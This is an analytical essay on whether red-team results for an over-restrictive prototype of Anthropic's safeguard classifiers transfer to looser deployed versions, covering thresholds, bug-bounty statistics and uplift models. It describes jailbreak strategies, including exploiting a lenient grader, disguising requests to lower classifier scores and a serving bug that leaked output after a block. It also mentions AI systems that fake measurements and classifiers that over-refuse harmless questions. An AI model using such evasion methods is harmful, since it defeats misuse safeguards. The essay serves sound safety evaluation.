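# Does the robustness of an over-restrictive safeguard prototype carry over to the deployed system?

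## Why a safeguard is tested in one form and shipped in another

Companies that run large language models use safeguards that should stop people from using a model to, say, make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network. One safeguard is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Training isn't enough, because people keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give content its safeguards should stop. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training techniques do not make refusals robust enough. So developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of the main model (the protected model) and block whatever looks harmful.

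A developer may first build a classifier far too strict for customers, invite people to attack it, find that it holds, and then ship a looser and cheaper version. The test result applies to the strict version and may not carry over to the shipped one. The fullest public record on whether it does comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the company's chat service, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak. Its successor, which enforced a narrower set of rules, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with using no classifier.

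### How a classifier decides

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, and engineers train the classifiers to tell the two kinds apart.

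The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's request in a template. The template describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score is the probability the model assigns to "harmful" as the continuation.

The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer appear word by word, and words already on the screen can't be taken back. It therefore produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. The answer is stopped at the first score above the threshold. Engineers also train the input classifier to catch requests that try to get an answer past the output classifier.

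The system blocks a text when the text's score, s, is above a threshold, τ (tau), and otherwise lets it through. Training determines s, but an engineer can change τ without retraining.

### Two kinds of error

When a safeguard refuses to help a chemistry student with a hard problem, that is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the system blocks. Anthropic wants to avoid such refusals. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as something Claude should help with, and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals (the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention) as something it should not. But a classifier can mistake difficult chemistry for dangerous chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that their later classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style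 test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Basic questions can also trigger a filter. When a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filter handed the question to a weaker model, according to the newsletter's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The opposite error is a miss. For example, someone asks for help obtaining a restricted chemical, the score is just under τ, and the model answers. Misses are hard to count in real traffic because a developer who could recognise them all would have blocked them. Developers therefore collect or generate attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of those attacks that obtain harmful content.

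An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. Sharma and colleagues tested two sets of prompts on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had ordinary safety training and no classifiers. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a sample of prompts from human testers, and 86% of the time on a machine-generated set about chemical weapons. The lower rate is probably due to how often testers had changed the meaning of the original questions while trying to get them answered. The sets also differed in subject and grading, so the gap isn't evidence of a change in the model.

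Raising τ produces fewer false positives but more misses. Where to set it depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.38% then blocks about 380 harmless requests for every dangerous one in the traffic, and one with a rate of 44% blocks about 44,000. This is why the developers' priorities can look lax at first. Kramár and colleagues, working on classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about computer security.

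A developer can also make a safeguard over-restrictive on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the harm from a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers, because the requests it unblocks were unlikely to do damage in the first place.

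### What the testers are looking for

Red teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system in order to measure and improve it. Red teamers may be staff, contractors, government experts or members of the public competing for a reward. For safeguards against weapons, they mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain.

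A safeguard can let some harmful answers through and still count as having held, because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner needs dependable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a person must complete a chain of steps. The person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model would give, and 5% of the time with nothing useful. In a chain of ten steps, good answers to all ten give a 60% chance of finishing (0.95 to the tenth power), while good answers to five and nothing useful for the other five give a chance of about one in four million. The model treats the steps as independent and ignores the fact that people can notice a mistake and ask again, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but it seems right that gaps in the help sharply reduce the chance of finishing.

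It also means that "held", as a red-teaming result, is always shorthand for saying that a particular group of people, with a certain amount of time and feedback, did not get a certain number of answers at a certain level of detail.

### Why build a version nobody could use?

When Anthropic began this work, it was unclear whether any classifier could withstand determined attack. Researchers had described attacks of this general kind more than ten years earlier, and Anthropic knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. So it made sense to find out first whether robustness was possible at all, even if the classifier blocked many harmless requests. Reducing those false positives takes more examples of harmless requests, smaller classifiers and long tuning, and that work is wasted if the underlying method fails.

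Testing a strict version first also lets the developer drop a failed idea early, because attackers who get through a classifier at its strictest setting will get through at a looser one. Success is less informative, since a looser version may not be as robust, but it at least justifies moving to the next stage. The attacks tried along the way also provide material for later tests. Sharma and colleagues built part of their later attack set from techniques that Anthropic staff had found while red teaming prototypes.

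So the team put robustness first in the prototype's design and thresholds, and accepted refusal rates that the paper calls "impractically high". At a rate of 44%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would refuse 440,000 of them. No company could sell such a service, and users who moved to a less guarded competitor would still pose a risk there.

The other obstacle was computing overhead, the extra computation that a safeguard needs, as a percentage of what the protected model needs alone. The prototype's classifiers were adapted copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model can double the cost. Most of the overhead comes from the input classifier, which has to process all of the input. In the sample of Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimates, the average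 exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

Delay matters too, and avoiding it can reduce accuracy. If a safeguard checked each whole answer before showing it, users would have to wait. Anthropic wanted to show answers as they were generated, so it chose a type of output classifier that made word-by-word checking simpler, even though that type had scored somewhat worse in its own comparison.

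The pressure to reduce refusals and overhead continues after a usable version exists. Sharma and colleagues presented the successor's figures, 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals and 23.7% overhead, as compatible with deployment. A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, wrote that the same refusals and overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. They described a replacement that, by Anthropic's figures, has a 0.05% refusal rate and roughly 1% overhead. Each round of reductions changes the system that customers use.

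### From version A to version B

When one version of a safeguard withstands testing, its developer may infer that the version customers use is about as robust. Anthropic made this inference cautiously in 2025, when it wrote that its updated classifiers had "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations". The evidence for the update came from machine-generated attacks, whereas people had attacked the prototype for weeks.

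A safeguard can do well in testing simply because it is strict. A classifier that blocked every request would withstand any red team, but its perfect record would not be evidence about a version that answers questions. A prototype that refuses 44% of traffic is far less strict than that, but some of its resistance may also come from refusing so much. Its test results support conclusions about the deployed system only to the extent that the prototype held up because of something the deployed system still has.

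The tested system can also be weaker than the shipped one. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran on the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards that customers encounter, so they measure one layer and don't show how robust the combination is. The deployed system combines a classifier, threshold, protected model and serving software, often with further layers. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside safety training and classifiers.

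Four kinds of change can separate A from B, and they do not weaken the inference in the same way.

A change of threshold is the easiest change to reason about. If engineers raise τ and change nothing else, B blocks a subset of what A blocked, so every attack that beat A also beats B. B also lets through any attack that scores between the old and new thresholds. B therefore cannot be more robust than A, and how much less robust it is depends on how many attacks score in that range.

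This ordering may not hold after retraining, because new training data changes the scores, so B may miss some attacks that A caught and catch others that A missed. For the prototype's successor, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects and the amount of training data. It also left out the machine-generated attacks used to train the prototype, because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden subjects. The scope also changed, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the prototype to chemical weapons only in the version with the 0.38-point figure. With rules matching the prototype's broader scope, classifiers trained by the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is a fairer figure to compare with the prototype's 44%.

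The design can also change between testing and deployment, including the classifier's size, what it reads and how its parts fit together. Anthropic moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as the basis for its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were more robust when trained on the same data, so other improvements had to make up for the smaller size. Some later systems use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. Some use a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Such a design can fail on inputs that the older one handled correctly.

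The protected model can change even when the classifier does not. A more capable model gives more useful answers to requests the classifier misses, and it may understand disguised requests that would have confused the earlier model. A probe is even more vulnerable to this change because it was trained on the activations of one particular model. Anthropic's prototype guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor guarded the October 2024 version, a small change compared with later ones. Anthropic also changed the safeguard's threshold, training and design, so comparing the two systems cannot show which change made the difference.

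## What the test of the strict prototype established

Anthropic tested its prototype in 2024 through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. The bounty ran for two months on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and no one found a universal jailbreak. Judging whether that result carries over to a later version requires knowing more about it than that nobody broke the prototype.

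In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that the attack success rates people compare often measure different things. In their framework, a rate is meaningful only if the testers specify what counts as success, which harmful goals they sampled, what conditions the attackers worked under, and how they combined individual attempts into a score. In one comparison they examined, one attack method got a single try per question and the other got 392. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the second method could score higher without being any better.

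A claim that a safeguard held has much the same elements. Sharma and colleagues give enough detail to fill them in for the prototype.

| Element | The 2024 bug bounty |
|---|---|
| System | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) with input and output classifiers, at thresholds that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic |
| Attackers | 405 people invited, 183 active |
| Effort | An estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) |
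| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, fixed in advance |
| Success | One strategy that answers all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Grader | A language model with a checklist for each question |
| Outcome | 113 reports, none of which answered all ten |

When a developer ships a new version, the first row changes. The other rows determine how much there was to carry over.

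In the first row, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against systems with different safeguards. On a model with no safety training, 16% of the prompts obtained harmful answers. Ordinary safety training lowered that to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. A version with new classifiers has therefore replaced the part that produced the result. Roughly five in six of these prompts failed even without safeguards, which is a reason for caution in judging the attackers' effort.

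### Who attacked, and for how long

The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state which threat actor a safeguard is meant to stop. Anthropic had in mind a non-expert who wants to carry out a long scientific process and can't check the model's science. The testers were probably better at jailbreaking than that person. Anthropic received about 800 applications, used Claude 3 Opus to score them for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the best applicants. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak language models before, and some hunted bugs full-time. However, testers needed only 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers to count as "active".

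A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say a developer would have to show that its red-team testers are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and have good reason to try hard. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that red teams should get extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers do.

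Anthropic gave its testers advantages. It described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once. A real attacker would usually have to follow the instructions in an answer to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

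In other ways the testers posed less of a threat than a determined attacker would. They earned their reward for getting half the detail, so they had little reason to push a partly successful attack further. Selecting testers for ethical judgement was sensible, but it also screened out the kind of people the safeguard is meant to stop. And Clymer and colleagues would let a red team search the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks, which matters more once a product is public and thousands of users are sharing what they learn about it.

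Anthropic estimated the testers' hours from its usage logs. It divided the logs into slots of equal length and counted the slots in which each person sent at least one query. It chose the slot length by fitting the count to the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate their hours, so the true total could be lower. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's publicity is the lower end of the estimate's interval.

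The mean estimate is about 26 hours per active participant, or a little over three working days. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Those two weeks cover the whole project, not just the jailbreaking, but the comparison still suggests that the bounty is better evidence about many short efforts than about a few long ones.

### Ten questions and a checklist

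The wording of the success criterion matters because some attackers got quite far. HackerOne and Anthropic set aside 28 of the 113 reports, mostly because they were not applicable or dealt with the wrong subject. Of the remaining 85, nine answered more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best individual reached six across all their submissions combined.

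There was no universal jailbreak under the bounty's rules, which required answers to all ten questions. But Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, and answering nine of the ten would presumably meet that definition. In its 2026 tests of later classifiers, Anthropic treated an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions at half detail. The nine best reports on the prototype come close to that threshold, and some may cross it. Comparing "none found" across the two tests requires applying the same criterion to both.

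The result also depends on which questions Anthropic picked. Testers obtained half-detail answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports, but to the hardest in only four. The prototype would have looked much weaker if all ten questions had been like the easiest. As a group, the testers obtained half-detail answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues combined the reports of each person but not those of different people, which is reasonable for a lone attacker but overstates the safeguard's robustness if attackers cooperate.

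To grade an answer, Anthropic collected answers to the same question from a model without safety training and had a language model list the key points they shared. A grader then counted how many of these points appeared in the tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the answers from the model without safety training.

The grading rewarded answers for mentioning the right things, whether or not they were useful. Long answers gained points just by including more, and general technical text on a related but harmless subject could score well. In one example in the paper, a tester's answer got eight points out of twelve and an unguarded model's answer got ten, though Anthropic's researchers judged the tester's answer less useful. They concluded that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers. The bounty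 did not check whether an answer addressed the original question, so Anthropic added a final check for this in its later automated tests.

These flaws raised the attackers' scores, so they don't weaken the finding that nobody answered all ten. If anything, the counts of six and more at half detail are too high. A checklist can also miss a good answer that uses an unusual method, and Sharma and colleagues accept that their grader may have made both kinds of error.

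Grading errors are more troublesome when someone compares two versions. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured attack success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Grader errors distort the measured rate more as safeguards improve. If only 2% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of the real successes but wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 11.6%, and most of that comes from failed attacks.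 A new version that writes longer or vaguer answers could therefore look more or less robust without being so.

### The break that did not count

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a bug in the software that delivered the answers. After the output classifier flagged an answer as harmful, the system could still send up to 128 more tokens, very roughly a hundred words. Sharma and colleagues attributed the result to this bug and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers.

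That is fair if the claim is about classifiers. But the bounty participants were attacking a complete system, which leaked for a while, and customers also use complete systems. A developer who keeps the classifier unchanged but rewrites the delivery software could introduce the same fault, and testing the classifier's scores would not reveal it.

### What zero breaks can prove

Medical researchers often have to interpret a zero, for example when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The size of the trial then gives an upper limit on the risk.

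If an event has probability π in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n it is very nearly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Treating each hour of the bounty as a trial gives an upper bound of 3/4,720, or 0.64 universal jailbreaks per thousand hours. At that rate, the whole programme would produce three jailbreaks on average, and would produce none about one time in twenty. Because the number of hours is uncertain, the bound could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.93. If the claim is about the complete system, the serving fault counts as one break and the bound rises to about 1.0.

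The true rate could be far lower than these upper limits. But even a limit of 0.64 per thousand hours is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users, because it allows for one universal jailbreak in every 1,600 hours of skilled work. This limit also applies only to the strict system.

The bigger problem is that 26 hours of attack by one person are not 26 independent attempts, because that person brings the same skills and habits to each hour. If success depends mainly on who is trying, it makes more sense to count people than hours. None of the 183 people succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would. As many as 16 in a thousand could therefore succeed.

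Data from ordinary software support measuring testing effort by the number of testers rather than the hours they work. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, and that total discoveries grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers. They explain this by suggesting that each person tries things others would not think of. Jailbreaks may behave differently from software bugs, but if they are at all similar, Anthropic would learn more from a thousand new testers than from another thousand hours of work by the existing ones.

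Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of bug discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after a programme's launch, so when a programme had been running ten times as long, the rate was about 40% of what it had been. Part of this decline came from researchers moving to newer programmes where bugs were easier to find, so a quiet final month doesn't prove that few bugs remain. Some attacks may also take one person several hundred hours to develop, and people working 26 hours each may not find one, however many of them there are.

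A deployed product also receives far more queries than a test does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then measures how the highest of those probabilities grows with the sample size. With 900 queries, the method predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of its misuse forecasts. Near misses in a bug bounty therefore contain useful information even when nobody finds a universal jailbreak. Nine reports with seven or more answers suggest a system under some strain. If the best report had contained only two, the count of universal jailbreaks would still be zero, but the outlook would be much better.

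The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious about red teaming in general. Bugs often go undetected, especially when testers have limited access or resources, and results can depend on the team's members, instructions and number of attack rounds. Anthropic soon had its own example when one team found a universal jailbreak in a later version, which it had opened to the public for a week in February 2025.

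### From answers to a finished weapon

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the prototype would reduce the chance that someone completes a dangerous project. They used the chain-of-steps model again, this time with 50 steps and half-detailed answers. They assumed that a half-detailed answer gets a person through a step 50% of the time, and that a fully detailed answer still does so 95% of the time.

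They took the best tester's six full answers out of ten and assumed that an attacker would get full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of success at each step is 0.95 with an unguarded model and 0.77 with the safeguard. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) without the safeguard and about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with it, so the safeguard makes success about 36,000 times less likely. The paper reports a median reduction of 100,000-fold, which comes from random sampling and so needn't equal the ratio of these two averages.

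Suppose now that a later version is somewhat leakier. The same arithmetic gives:

| Steps with a fully detailed answer | Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Reduction compared with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.770 | 1 in 470,000 | 36,000-fold |
| 70% | 0.815 | 1 in 28,000 | 2,100-fold |
| 80% | 0.860 | 1 in 1,900 | 145-fold |
| 90% | 0.905 | 1 in 150 | 11-fold |
| 100% | 0.950 | 1 in 13 | none |

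Every ten percentage points meant a loss by a factor of between eleven and seventeen. A version that fully answers nine questions in ten has lost nearly all of the claimed benefit, though it might still count as never "universally" jailbroken, because its safeguards held on the tenth.

The bounty could not measure the 60% accurately enough for such a sensitive calculation. If the ten questions were a random sample of the steps in a real project, a result of six out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the true share. The reduction would be about nineteenfold at 88% and more than two billionfold at 26%. The value of a half-detailed answer is also a guess. If such an answer got people through a step 80% of the time instead of 50%, the prototype's 36,000-fold reduction would shrink to 26-fold.

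Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and some of their choices make the safeguard look worse than it probably was. The 60% comes from the best of 183 testers, who had feedback that a criminal wouldn't get and was scored by a lenient grader, so a typical novice would do worse.

### If the steps are not independent

The model treats the 50 steps as independent, so success at one does not affect the chance of success at the next. This simplification matters more than anything else in the calculation.

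If an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a method that gets full answers at every step, and otherwise gets half-detailed answers throughout, the average success per step is still 0.77. But the chance of finishing is now about 60% of 7.7%, or 4.6%, so the safeguard has reduced the risk by 40% instead of by a factor of 36,000.

A method that works at every step is a universal jailbreak, so assuming independence is close to assuming that no universal jailbreak exists. If one attacker in a hundred has one that gives full detail, the overall reduction cannot be more than a hundredfold, however well the safeguard does against the other 99. The bounty cannot rule out a share that large, because its upper bound is 1.6% of testers, which would limit the reduction to about sixtyfold. The 100,000-fold figure may be right for attackers who have no universal jailbreak, but the test was too small to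 support it for attackers in general.

People can also retry a failed step. If they notice the failure and get one more attempt using the same answer, the chance of completing a step rises to about 0.90 with the safeguard and 0.9975 without it, and the reduction over 50 steps falls to about 190-fold. With three attempts at each step, it is thirteenfold. These figures probably understate the safeguard's effect in real laboratory work, where a failure may be expensive or hard to recognise, and a wrong instruction is still wrong on the second attempt. Still, it is more realistic to assume that people can correct some mistakes than that they get only one attempt at each step.

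Clymer and colleagues avoid the chain of probabilities by asking how much a safeguard delays the attacker. Suppose a project needs r answers and a person can use Q answers a day. Without safeguards, the person needs r/Q days. With safeguards, the person reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the total time spent evading the safeguards to get r answers. The remaining risk depends on how many people would persist for that long.

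In an example with invented numbers, someone who needs 50 answers and gets five a day finishes in ten days. If each answer takes another half-day of jailbreaking, the total is 35 days. If they instead spend 20 days finding a universal jailbreak that then works every time, the total is 30 days, and anyone who gets a copy needs only about ten. The chain model leaves out correlation between answers, which appears here as a flattening of the E(r) curve.

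Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this approach, including that an AI assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. They say that some of these assumptions are false, but that all of them can be made cautious. Google DeepMind writes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

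The time curves are more useful, though, for comparing versions. Two systems can both finish a bounty with no universal jailbreak even if testers needed 40 hours to get their sixth answer from the first and four hours from the second. A developer who recorded how long each tester took to get each answer would see that the second system was less robust. Sharma and colleagues published total hours and final scores for the prototype, which are not enough to draw the curves.

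## Loosening the threshold

Suppose Anthropic had kept the prototype's classifiers from the bounty and only raised their thresholds, until the system refused 1.74% of ordinary traffic instead of 44%. In fact, Anthropic also retrained the classifiers. But when only the thresholds change, part of the answer follows from logic alone.

### Breaks carry over, resistance may not

An attack passes the strict version if its score s ≤ τ. If engineers raise the threshold to τ′, then s ≤ τ < τ′, so every attack that passes the strict version also passes the loose one. This includes universal jailbreaks, since a strategy that gets ten answers past the strict version gets the same ten past the loose one.

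Blocking every tested attack at the strict threshold doesn't guarantee robustness at a looser one, because new attacks can succeed by scoring between τ and τ′.

The output classifier scores an answer token by token, but raising its threshold from τ to τ′ can never stop an answer sooner, because any score above τ′ is also above τ. For any given answer, the user of the loose version therefore sees everything the user of the strict version would have seen, and possibly more. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but the loose version shows at least as much of every possible answer, so raising the threshold can't lower the attacker's overall chance of success.

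The text a user sees before a classifier stops an answer can be harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the token where its score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model compare the text before that point with an unguarded model's answer. In 117 cases the user would already have seen harmful content. A count of blocked answers would have missed these cases, which were about a third as numerous as the roughly 330 answers the system let through completely. Raising the threshold can lengthen the text shown before a stop but cannot shorten it.

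All this assumes the scores stay the same. In the 2026 system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a moving average smooths a probe's scores so that one oddly scored word can't stop an answer. If engineers change the averaging as well as the threshold, the scores change too, and an attack that beat the old version may fail against the new one. The same can happen in a system with two classifiers if engineers raise one threshold and lower the other.

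### How many more attacks get through?

The size of the loss depends on how many attacks score between the two thresholds. The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0, the scores of harmful attempts follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

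false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(τ), and miss rate = Φ(τ − 3).

At a threshold of 0.15, the classifier would refuse 44% of harmless traffic and miss 0.2% of harmful attempts. Raising the threshold to 2.11 would reduce refusals of harmless traffic to 1.74%, but the classifier would then miss about 19% of harmful attempts, some 85 times as many.

| Harmless traffic refused | Threshold | Harmful attempts missed | Gap between the means that would keep misses at 0.2% |
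|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.15 | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 4% | 4.1 |
| 1.74% | 2.11 | 19% | 5.0 |
| 0.38% | 2.67 | 37% | 5.5 |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 61% | 6.1 |

The lower refusal rates are those of Anthropic's later systems, but those systems had different classifiers, so the misses are not estimates for them. The last column gives the improvement needed from retraining. To refuse only 1.74% of harmless traffic and still miss only 0.2% of attacks, the engineers would have to widen the gap between the two means from 3 to about 5.

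Loosening a very strict threshold reduces detection only slightly at first. At any threshold τ, the percentage points of detection lost for each point of refusals avoided equal the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one, which here is e^(3τ − 4.5). This ratio is about 0.02 at the strict threshold and about 6 at a refusal rate of 1.74%. Going from 44% refusals to 10% adds only four points of misses. A developer who loosens a prototype in stages can therefore see almost no damage at first and much more later.

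Loosening the threshold may still be worthwhile. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, lowering the false-positive rate from 44% to 1.74% spares more than 420,000 harmless requests per million and lets through about two more dangerous ones. However, this assumes that people ask only once. Someone who sends ten independent variations of a dangerous request has a 2% chance of getting at least one past the strict threshold and an 87% chance with the loose one.

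### Curves from real classifiers

Real scores may not follow normal curves, though there is some precedent for assuming they do. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies how to detect AI systems that fake the measurements used to check them. It fitted two normal curves to a detector's scores and used them to pick a threshold that should have missed 5% of the fakes. The actual miss rates for two detectors were fairly close, at 3.8% and 3.5%. But the paper also warns that in real data each group may form several clusters, which two curves would fit poorly.

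Some classifiers produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a safeguard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. When the safeguard was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless content, its detection rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level. If wrongly flagged requests and real attacks both score one, no threshold can separate them, so loosening such a safeguard slightly may remove most of its detection at once.

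Researchers usually show the trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks detected against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. OpenAI publishes one for a jailbreak check that can run on different language models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the check detected 99.7% of attacks when it ran on GPT-5, 100% when it ran on GPT-4.1, and 0% when it ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini.

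These figures can't be extended to the refusal rates of a large consumer service. OpenAI drew 4,000 conversations for the test, half of them harmless, so a single false positive would be a rate of 0.05%. The harmless conversations were also synthetic. GPT-4.1 expanded single prompts into longer dialogues, and these may be easier to tell from attacks than real users' conversations are.

People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. The AUROC is useless for judging a change of threshold, because it is the same at every threshold. The classifier in the worked example has a high AUROC of 0.98 but misses 61% of attacks when it refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real detectors that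 read a model's internal signals. Some had a high AUROC but caught few attacks of a particular type at a low false positive rate.

OpenAI has also published detailed results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It would flag an estimated 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Raising the existing tool's threshold would probably not have achieved this, since the tool would have missed any abusive images that scored between the old and new thresholds. So a fall in false positives doesn't by itself show that a developer has weakened a safeguard. But average results can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child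 Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

Anthropic has published only one operating point, where the prototype refused 44% of traffic, and no curve showing how robustness varies with the threshold. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how much robustness the prototype would have lost if only the threshold had been raised.

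### Attackers who respond to the threshold

Even a complete curve would describe only a fixed set of attacks. A person whose request fails will rewrite it and try again, and each rewrite changes the score. So the scores of harmful attempts depend on the attackers' skill and patience, and on the threshold they are trying to get under.

In the worked example, a typical attack starts with a score of 3. To pass, the attacker must lower that score by 2.85 at the strict threshold but by only 0.89 at the loose one. If effort is proportional to the reduction, passing the loose threshold takes less than a third of the effort.

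The 85-fold difference also shrinks as attackers get better at lowering their scores. If they learn to lower all their scores by one unit, misses rise to 3% at the strict threshold and 54% at the loose one, a ratio of 17. If they learn to lower them by three, harmful attempts score just like harmless ones, and misses rise to 56% and 98%, so neither setting is much use against a very good attacker.

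Disguising a request heavily enough to lower its score usually makes it harder for the protected model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker facing a looser threshold can presumably use less disguise and so get better answers. If so, loosening a classifier increases both the number and the quality of the harmful answers that get through, and an attack success rate measures only the number.

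A developer could take the stored scores from a bounty and count how many blocked attempts would have passed at a higher threshold. This takes very little work and gives a useful first estimate, but the estimate is probably too low. The testers moved on when they saw a block, but if they had got through, they would have built on what worked. Sharma and colleagues also observe that attackers tend to target a system's weakest component, which in the bounty seemed to be the grading. If the classifier had been looser, the testers might have spent their time on that instead.

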